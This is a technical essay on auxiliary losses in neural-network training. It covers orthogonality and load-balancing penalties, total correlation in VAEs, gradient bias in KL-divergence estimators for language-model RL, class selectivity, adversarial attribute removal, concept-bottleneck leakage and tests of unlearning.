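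Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with the natural course of training, but does not test this. Chance may account for part of the rise, particularly at the smallest weight, where the penalty adds only about 0.00002 per layer to a main loss of about 1.8. That seems too little to raise the overlap by 39%. Kim does not report the spread between seeds for the overlaps, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a steady rise across five settings. The optimiser may also handle the two losses badly together, or the code may contain a mistake. A sign error would reward overlap, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the reward could reach 5.6 per layer, and the overlap would probably have risen far above 0.003.

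Training an already trained model on the penalty alone for a few hundred steps would narrow down the cause. If the overlap does not fall, the fault is in the penalty's code or its optimiser settings. Kim reports no such test, so we can't tell from the study whether orthogonality penalties in general have this effect.

The penalty also had very little to remove. At $\lambda = 0$ the overlap was 0.000543, which corresponds to a typical angle of 88.7 degrees, and even the highest value in the table corresponds to about 87 degrees. But two random matrices of this size would have an overlap of about one in a million, so the overlap probably grows during ordinary training. If it does, a rising curve would not by itself show that the penalty had failed. The last two layers had about ten times the weight overlap of the earlier ones, so they account for most of the average over layers.

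Activation overlap stayed between 0.56 and 0.60. Across the seven loss weights, its correlation with weight overlap was $r = -0.293$ ($p = 0.523$), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.857 to 0.590. Seven runs are too few to support Kim's conclusion that the two are independent, because the interval includes strong relationships in both directions. The more useful finding is that activation overlap was about a thousand times weight overlap in the baseline, so weight overlap would have been a badly misleading guide to the outputs.

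Since the penalty never reduced weight overlap, the experiment can't show how reducing it would affect the outputs or performance. At $\lambda = 0.001$, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 5.94 ± 0.08 to 6.00 ± 0.32 over five seeds, which is not a significant change. This result is evidence against using this penalty in this setup, but it provides little evidence about whether more orthogonal experts would help.

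### Orthogonal weights with identical outputs

Even if the penalty had worked perfectly, it would not have guaranteed different outputs. Consider two experts that only multiply their input by a matrix:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two experts can have weight matrices that flatten to $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,0,0,-1)$. The inner product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the weights are orthogonal and the orthogonality loss is zero. But for the input $x = (1,0)$, both experts output $(1,0)$.

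Other inputs also produce overlapping outputs. For an input $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the outputs have length one and inner product $\cos^2\theta - \sin^2\theta = \cos 2\theta$. If all directions are equally common, the average of $\cos^2 2\theta$ is one half, so the activation overlap is 0.5 while the weight overlap is zero.

In general, the inner product of the flattened matrices is the trace of $W_1^\top W_2$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The inner product of the outputs is $x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, x$, which also depends on the off-diagonal entries and the input. The outputs are orthogonal on every input only if $W_1^\top W_2$ is antisymmetric, a much stronger condition than zero trace. If $W_2$ were a rotation by 90 degrees instead, the outputs would always be orthogonal. The loss is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

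Real experts also apply a nonlinear function and usually a second weight matrix, which Kim's loss did not constrain. Their inputs may lie mostly in a few directions. Kim proposes penalising activation overlap instead. Activation overlap depends on the text, so a researcher who penalised it would have to measure it on held-out text.

### When averaging over small batches gives the wrong answer

Mixture-of-experts models also provide an example of a term whose meaning changes with the batch size. A load-balancing loss encourages the router to use all the experts about equally. A common form is

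$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it.

Suppose a model has two experts and sends all code to one and all stories to the other, with complete certainty. The loss on a batch of code is $2 \times (1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0) = 2$, the worst possible value, and the loss on a batch of stories is also 2. But if we pool the two batches before computing the fractions, the loss is $2 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 1$, which means perfectly even use. Averaging the small-batch losses over a million batches would still give 2. An offline check therefore has to pool the fractions before computing the loss, rather than average the logged losses.

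*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared the two versions in language models of three sizes. In the two larger models, each processor handled only one or two sequences at once, so the small-batch version required balance within a very small sample of text. Models trained with the pooled version performed better. Their experts specialised by subject, while those trained with the small-batch version hardly did, because that loss penalised the specialisation that makes separate experts useful.

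### Independent samples and correlated means

Disentanglement research shows how much it can matter where a quantity is measured. Roughly, a representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size or position, affects only one coordinate. Most disentanglement methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each coordinate, the model draws a random sample from the corresponding normal distributions, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that sample.

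Several methods add a penalty on the total correlation of the samples,

$$\text{TC}(z) = \text{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of samples over the whole data set. Total correlation is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. After training, however, researchers usually discard the random sampling and use the means as the representation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, measured the total correlation of both the samples and the means. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on each of seven data sets. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, so in that sense the methods worked, but the total correlation of the means generally rose.

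For example, suppose the samples of two coordinates each have variance 1, made up of variation in the means plus independent noise. The noise weakens the correlation between the samples but doesn't affect the correlation between the means.

| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correlation of the means | 0.3 | 0.9 |
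| Correlation of the samples | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Total correlation of the means | 0.047 | 0.830 |
| Total correlation of the samples | 0.038 | 0.004 |

For two jointly normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12 \log(1-\rho^2)$, which gives the last two rows. The penalty on the samples has fallen by 90%, but the representation researchers would use is far more correlated than before.

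The DIP-VAE-I method was an exception in that the total correlation of its means stayed low. It penalises the covariance of the means directly, so training acts on the same vectors that researchers later use.

Locatello and colleagues computed total correlation by fitting a normal distribution to the vectors. This method detects only linear correlation, so it would miss the dependence in the earlier example of two random signs and their product. However, the pattern was largely the same for the average mutual information between pairs of coordinates, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the normal approximation.

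The estimates used in training have errors. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) trains a classifier alongside the VAE to distinguish real samples from samples whose coordinates have been shuffled independently, and derives the total correlation from the classifier's output. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) found that this method underestimates the true value, and instead computed total correlation offline by direct sampling. Direct sampling takes more computation, which is acceptable for a final measurement because it runs less often than a loss.

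Offline estimates need checking too. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) tested estimators on normal distributions whose total correlation can be calculated from a formula. One estimator was generally too low. Others were too high when the representation had many coordinates and the true value was small, as it should be if the penalty succeeds. It is sensible to test any estimator first on data with a known answer, at the size and range where it will be used.

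### Independent coordinates are not enough

Suppose that total correlation really is zero, for the means as well as the samples. The representation may still be completely entangled. Let an image depend on two independent standard normal factors, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for position, and let the model represent them as

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

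The new coordinates are also independent standard normals, so their total correlation is zero. But changing the size alone changes both of them.

Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed into new coordinates that are also independent. Their proof transforms each factor into a normal variable, rotates the result so that every coordinate depends on every factor, and transforms back. The mixed coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, and a suitably adjusted decoder produces the same images from them. No method that uses only the images can determine which set is the real one. They conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless the model and the data have some helpful structure. A method may still succeed on real data that has such structure, but the loss alone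 can't show that it has succeeded. *Disentangling by Factorising* had already called low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for meaningful disentangling.

The experiments support this. Scores that need no labels, including the estimated total correlation, did not reliably identify the models that did well on disentanglement measures. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in those measures, and adding penalty strength raised this to 59%. The rest came from the seed, so comparing one run at $\lambda = 0$ with one run at a higher value could easily give the wrong answer. More disentangled models also did not reliably learn later tasks from fewer examples, though Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled.

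### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

With some losses, the logged value is correct but the gradient is wrong. This happens with a common penalty in reinforcement learning for language models, where training raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. To keep the model close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from, researchers penalise the divergence between them:

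$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer $y$, and $\beta$ usually denotes the weight of the penalty. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so the code estimates the divergence from answers that the model has written. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, three common estimates are

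$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition. The average of $k_3$ is also the divergence, because the average of $r$ is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. Many people use $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than $k_1$. The estimate $k_2$ is biased.

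Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that an unbiased estimate of the divergence need not have an unbiased gradient. A change in the parameters changes both the number that the code computes for an answer and how often the model gives that answer. The true gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

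If the code simply adds $k$ to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed and computes only the first part. For $k_1$ this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y) \frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The penalty therefore has no effect on average. The part that the code leaves out contains the entire true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[-\log r\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$.

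For $k_3$, we need $\nabla r = -r\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$, which gives $\nabla k_3 = (1 - r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, as we have just seen, and the rest is

$$\mathbb{E}[-r\, \nabla \log \pi(y)] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The code multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ by $1 - r$ where it should use $-\log r$, which gives the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. The two factors are close when the models nearly agree. At $r = 0.9$, they are 0.100 and 0.105. If an answer is a thousand times less likely under the reference model than under the trained model ($r = 0.001$), they are 0.999 and 6.9, so the penalty is much too weak. If it is a hundred times more likely ($r = 100$), they are −99 and −4.6.

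The term $r - 1$ is in $k_3$ only to reduce variance. Multiplying it by a constant $c$ does not change the average estimate but, as Tang and Munos show, multiplies the average gradient by $c$. The penalty would do nothing at $c = 0$ and would push the model away from the reference at $c = -1$, yet the average logged value would still be correct in both cases.

Some code puts the estimate in the reward instead of the loss, so it computes only the second part of the gradient. This is correct for $k_1$, whose first part is zero, but not for $k_3$. The table shows this for a model with two possible answers and one parameter, the log-odds of the first answer. The model gives the first answer with probability $p$, and the reference model gives it with probability $q$.

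| | Value, $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ | Gradient | Value, $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact divergence | 0.368 | 0.198 | 1.614 | 1.149 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0.368 | 0 | 1.614 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 | 3.943 | 1.149 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 | 1.614 | 0.490 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 | 1.614 | 1.149 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 | 1.614 | 0.659 |

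In the loss, $k_2$ has the right gradient but the wrong value, so it is suitable for training but not for logging. $k_3$ has the right value, but its gradient can be too large or too small, so it is suitable only for logging. If $k_3$ is used in the reward, the gradient can even have the wrong sign, which moves the model further from the reference.

### How much the wrong gradient matters in practice

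The effect depends on how far the model is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest this was because the model stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are similar. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the divergence is large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, whereas $k_3$ did little to reduce it.

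*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss on two language models. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was sometimes unstable and otherwise gave results similar to training without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With $k_3$ in the reward, performance partly or completely collapsed at every weight tested. With $k_3$ in the loss, training was stable but the models did worse than with $k_1$ in the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative advantage of $k_1$ in the reward was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions.

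That last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient's direction. The two methods can exert different amounts of pressure at the same $\beta$, and lower values of $\beta$ gave better results with both. Some of the advantage could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the methods at equal measured divergence, as Tang and Munos did, would separate the two explanations.

The fault seems to be common. It arises with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm whose standard form adds $k_3$ to the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that nearly every GRPO implementation has the fault and that the penalty therefore barely restrains the model. The claim about the penalty is too general, because Tang and Munos found little difference when the divergence was low.

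Several recent methods correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by $w = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers. If the model has not changed since then, $w$ equals 1 and has no effect on the value. But its gradient is $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which supplies the missing part:

$$\nabla (w k_3) = \big[(1 - r) + (r - 1 - \log r)\big] \nabla \log \pi(y) = -\log r\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

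*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, so that the same term can be used for both logging and training. It also notes that the gradient of $k_2$ is biased if the model has changed since it generated the answers. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ itself, partly because $k_3$ contains an exponential that can make training unstable.

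Another error is possible because a language model writes one token at a time. Much of the code sums a separate penalty for each token. Even if each penalty has the right gradient, the sum of these gradients omits an early token's effect on the divergence at later ones, for example when that token starts an answer on a subject where the two models disagree. The full gradient multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ for each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos found that including these later terms reduced the divergence faster.

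A researcher can test such a gradient before the full training run. On a toy problem with few possible outputs, the exact gradient is a short sum, and the average gradient from the real code should approach it as the number of samples grows. Shah and colleagues did this with short binary sequences, using 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Of the four combinations, only $k_1$ in the reward had a consistently small bias. During the full run, the researcher can log an unbiased estimate of the divergence and compare it with the same estimate from a run at $\beta = 0$. With $k_1$ in the loss, the two estimates should be about the same on average, however large $\beta$ is.

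## Measuring the property with a test that training did not use

Suppose the intended quantity has fallen, on held-out data and in the right part of the network. The model may still lack the target property, just as two experts with orthogonal weights could give identical outputs. To find out, a researcher needs an independent measure, which played no part in training the model or in choosing it. It should differ from the auxiliary loss in three ways:

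- Form: a measure calculated from the loss, such as its square root, can never disagree with it. A useful measure gives a bad score to at least some of the models that have a low loss without the property.
- Data: a model can learn to satisfy the loss only on its training examples.
- Fitted parts: some losses contain a trained component, such as an adversary. The main model has adapted to that component, so the researcher should train a new one after the main model is finished.

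Choosing a model by its score on a measure counts as using that measure. If a researcher trains twenty models and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck, so the researcher needs new data or a different measure for the final result.

A good way to design the test is to assume that the loss has failed and ask where the failure could be. A loss that was meant to remove information from single units may leave it in combinations of units. A loss that only made an adversary fail may leave the information in a form the adversary can't decode. A loss that changed the outputs may leave it in earlier layers.

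### Class selectivity in single units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, looked for such hiding places unusually thoroughly. They wanted to know whether image classifiers need class-selective units, meaning units that respond much more to one class of image than to others. For each unit they computed a selectivity index,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

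where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

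The index is differentiable, so it can serve as an auxiliary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \overline{SI}.$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average index over the units of each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalises selectivity and a negative one rewards it. (Leavitt and Morcos write the weight with the opposite sign.)

They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20 seeds for each value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the mean index fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, a rise far larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.18 and 0.13 points. At $\lambda = 3$ the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. They computed these values on the whole test set and chose when to stop training by validation accuracy,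 so they did not use the index to select models.

### Looking for selectivity that the index misses

The index can fall without a unit becoming any less selective. A unit that averages 2 on cats and 0 on everything else has an index of 1. Adding 9 to all its activations changes the averages to 11 and 9 and the index to 0.1. The unit still distinguishes cats as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 9.

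Leavitt and Morcos also used a metric called precision, which would expose this. It is the share of a unit's $N$ most activating test images that belong to the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change which images those are, so precision stays the same. Precision is not differentiable, so training could not have followed its gradient. The penalty consistently reduced both precision and the index.

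The two metrics disagreed in some networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained to be more selective. In ResNet20, a smaller network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10, the relationship between the metrics became less consistent at large weights. They suggest that units that are nearly always inactive could explain this. A unit that responds to ten cat pictures and nothing else has an index of 1. Its precision, with $N = 1{,}000$, is 0.11, because the other 990 images come from every class and the unit has zero activation on all of them.

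They decided against metrics that relate a unit's activity to the accuracy of the network's answers. They wanted to find out how selectivity affects accuracy, and they could not have done so with a measure of selectivity that already included accuracy.

Both the index and precision measure one unit at a time, so they can miss selectivity in combinations of units. Suppose unit 1's activation is an image's brightness, plus 1 if the image shows a cat, and unit 2's activation is the brightness alone. Brightness averages 10 in every class but varies a lot between images. Unit 1 then averages 11 on cats and 10 on everything else, so its index is 0.05. The images that activate it most are mainly bright ones of all classes. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else, so the index of this combination is 1.

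Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only moved selectivity into combinations of units. The first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes two sets of activations for the same images and finds linear combinations of each that correlate as strongly as possible. From this they defined a distance that is zero if one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other, such as a rotation. If the penalty had only moved selectivity, a penalised network should be about as close to an ordinary network as to another penalised network with a different seed. In ResNet18, penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty weight except the smallest, 0.1. In ResNet20, this was true at every weight. The difference grew with the weight.

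This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but the other changes could be unrelated to selectivity. The baseline also uses only pairs of penalised networks, so if ordinary networks vary more between seeds, that would account for part of the difference.

The other test measured selectivity in the combinations. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity index. They fitted the directions on validation images and computed the index on test images. They call the result an upper bound on the selectivity that a linear projection can recover, although a numerical search may miss the true maximum. This value fell as the penalty's weight rose, which is good evidence that the penalty removed selectivity from the network instead of just moving it into the combinations.

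In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed with the weight. Leavitt and Morcos suggest this is because these layers are close to the output. The output layer computes one linear combination of activations for each class, and the network can be accurate only if those combinations distinguish the classes.

The accuracy results fit this pattern. Penalising only the first three layers of ResNet18 improved its accuracy, while penalising only the last three raised it by less than half a point at best. The study's evidence that networks need little class selectivity is therefore strongest for the early layers. A single average over the whole network would not have shown this difference.

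Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every weight tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at $\lambda = -5$. In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity also produced many dead units, which output zero for every input, and these could have explained the drop. Leavitt and Morcos retrained the network with an activation function that prevents dead units, and accuracy still fell sharply.

### A new classifier against a beaten adversary

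Losses with an adversary need a different kind of test. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. In each case they trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's race (which an earlier project had inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. For each attribute, the tweets were split evenly between two groups, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

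In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment task, the adversary trained to predict race had an accuracy of 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, so the information seemed to be gone. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same data. It reached 56.0%, which showed that some information about race remained. On 166,000 tweets that neither the network nor the adversary had seen, the attacker's accuracy was higher still, at 59.7%.

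The adversary was close to 50% in the other settings too, but the attacker was not:

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed a fair amount of information about race, but little about gender or age. A likely reason that attackers recover information the adversary misses is that the adversary has to learn while the network keeps changing, so the network only has to avoid the signals the adversary currently uses. The attacker trains on a fixed network. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because attackers still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy when Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested them entirely within the original training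 data.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting removed all the information. Even an attacker accuracy of 50% would not have proved that the information was gone, because one classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best classifier could achieve.

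### Why removal can fail even with a good probe

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that removing an attribute from a representation can fail even if the probe predicts the attribute perfectly. They consider representations in which one group of features describes the attribute and another describes the main task. The attribute's features are enough to predict it without error, but a probe may still use the main-task features too.

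For example, suppose a representation has one feature for profession, positive for doctors and negative for teachers, and one for gender, positive for women and negative for men:

| | Profession feature | Gender feature | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, doctor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, teacher | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Woman, teacher | −1 | 3 | −2.8 |
| Man, doctor | 1 | −3 | 2.8 |

A probe can predict gender perfectly from the gender feature alone, and the examples nearest its decision boundary are then at a distance of 1. If the probe gives equal weight to both features, all four examples are at a distance of $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$. A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss on separable data eventually maximises the distance to the nearest examples, so it will use profession as well.

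A common removal method deletes the direction that the probe uses, which leaves only the profession feature minus the gender feature, divided by $\sqrt2$. The last column of the table shows that the woman doctor and the man teacher are now identical, so their professions are lost. The other two people are still far apart, so both their gender and their profession remain readable. The removal has destroyed useful information and left some of the gender information it was supposed to remove, and repeating it can eventually destroy all the information.

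Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training. Under their assumptions, an encoder that keeps the attribute can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, while separating the main task's classes by a wider margin. Training can therefore select the encoder that keeps the attribute, and the adversary's accuracy won't show the difference.

A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret if the attribute is correlated with the main task. If the two labels agree in 80% of cases, a probe can predict the attribute with 80% accuracy from a representation that encodes only the main label. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show whether removal was complete. When Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on unbalanced data, they avoided this problem by training and testing the attacker on balanced data.

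For this reason Kumar and colleagues measure whether the final classifier uses the attribute, without a probe. They take the examples in which the usual correlation is reversed, and compare the model's accuracy $\text{Acc}$ on them with the accuracy $\text{Acc}^*$ of a model that does not use the attribute. They train this comparison model only on examples with one value of the attribute, so that it has no correlation to learn. The spuriousness score is

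$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}^*} \right|.$$

If the model gets 60% of these examples right and the comparison model gets 80%, the score is 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also used synthetic sentences, where they could edit the attribute directly and see how the prediction changed. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with this more direct test. Adversarial training reduced the score on a task about contradictions between sentences, but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets.

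Two removal methods, deleting directions and adversarial training, could also make a classifier start using the attribute when it had not used it before.

Kumar and colleagues criticise Elazar and Goldberg for treating readable information as a failure, because a classifier may contain information that it never uses. Whether the criticism is right depends on the target property. If someone will publish the representations and wants to protect the privacy of the writers of the texts, it matters that an attacker can read the attribute. If only the classifier's decisions matter, it is better to measure how the classifier uses the attribute.

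### Concepts that contain more than their names

Concept bottleneck models have the opposite aim of ensuring that certain information is present and that the model predicts through it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network takes an X-ray as input and predicts a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs. A second network predicts the severity of arthritis from those concept predictions alone. Joint training minimises the severity error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so the concept error is an auxiliary loss.

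A low concept error shows that the concept predictions are accurate, but they may also contain other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose four patients all have bone spurs, and their arthritis has severity 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first network could give bone spurs a probability of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All four predictions count as correct, yet the second network can read the severity from the decimals. A doctor who looked only at the concepts would think the model had based its four different answers on the same finding.

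Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models with only one concept. They compared these with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in severity for two of the ten concepts, and for all ten together, averaged over five seeds:

| Training method | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
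|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the jointly trained model did almost as well as with all ten concepts, and far better than the concept's true value would allow. Its single concept output must therefore have contained much more information than the concept. The comparison with all ten concepts would not have revealed this leak, because the predictor given the true values does best in that comparison. However, leaking improves predictions more when the bottleneck is narrower, so a model with all ten concepts may leak less.

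In independent training, the second network learns from the true concepts, so training does not reward the first for adding extra information to its predictions. In sequential training, the first network learns only the concepts, and the second then learns from the first's predictions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that later work found leakage in sequential training too, and that leakage occurs when the concept predictions are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

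More recent measures also use the true concepts as the standard. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted concepts, and averages how much better the second performs as it adds concepts to both. Linear classifiers may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says task leakage occurs when the predicted concept $\hat C$ carries more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does, or $I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$.

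A model can get a good leakage score without using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed a similar measure for four architectures, with one seed each. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108, and a model called ECBM scored 0.0017, which means its concepts leak almost nothing. ECBM scored this low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage is only worth measuring in a model that uses its concepts, so a researcher should also change the concept values and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.

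### Retraining as a test of removal

Some auxiliary losses are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. The aim is usually a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on a certain set of examples, the forget set. The training objective typically has one term that raises the model's error on the forget set and another that preserves its performance on other data.

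Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six methods of this kind to a language model. All six reduced accuracy on the forget set, from 78.9% to as little as 58.2%. The researchers then briefly retrained the models on the forget set, and accuracy returned to about 77% for two of the methods. They conclude that unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than deleted it. However, a model that had never seen the forget set might also have learned it quickly. To tell whether the models recovered the knowledge or learned it again from scratch, a researcher would have to give the same brief training to a model that never saw the forget set.

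Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reduced this problem without a second model. They retrained on some of the removed facts and tested on others that no one could guess from the first group. If the model recovers those, the information must still have been in its weights. Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning on facts that the models had learned in their original training. They also warn that tests on facts added in a later round of training may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

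Researchers can run the full comparison on small image classifiers. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten networks on CIFAR10 with one class left out, and compared their internal representations with those of networks that had unlearned the class. Their similarity measure is 1 for representations that are identical except for rotation and scale. On images of the removed class, another network trained without the class averaged 0.80 in similarity to the ten. A network that had unlearned the class with a method called SCRUB never predicted it, but its similarity was only 0.52. The original network had a similarity of 0.58 before unlearning, so SCRUB had made its representation less like those of networks trained without the class.

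A low similarity does not prove that knowledge remains, because damage can also cause it. Another method had a similarity of 0.02, but its accuracy on the other classes had dropped to 28%. Yong and colleagues also measured how many training passes a network needs to recover the class, which is more direct evidence. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tried to restore the lost class without retraining, by adjusting activations in the middle layers. Much of the information came back for most of the 12 methods they tested.

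*Position* (2026) points out that a language model trained without a text may still give some probability to similar sentences, because other texts contain the same information. If an unlearned model never produces such sentences, it differs from the model it is supposed to imitate, so the right test result is not always zero.

### Choosing a measure for absence, presence or structure

The absence of information is the hardest kind of property to establish, because a better classifier might find what earlier ones missed. A researcher can train several new classifiers, at least one of them nonlinear, to predict the attribute from the frozen representation, and report the most accurate. Its accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of the same classifier trained on the representation of a model with $\lambda = 0$, and with the accuracy expected if the information were absent, which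 is above chance if the attribute is correlated with the task. If other people will be able to retrain the model, the test should include retraining. If only the model's decisions matter, it is better to edit the attribute in the input and see whether the output changes. Where editing is impractical, measuring the model's accuracy on examples that reverse the attribute's usual correlation with the task is a reasonable substitute.

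One successful probe on new data shows that a model contains certain information, provided that the probe could not have succeeded by using something correlated with it. But a loss meant to ground the model's answers in that information usually has to make the model use it too. Researchers can test this by changing the information inside the model, leaving everything else the same, and checking that the answer changes in the right direction. They should also remove the information and check whether performance drops, since a model that does just as well without it has another way to reach the answer.

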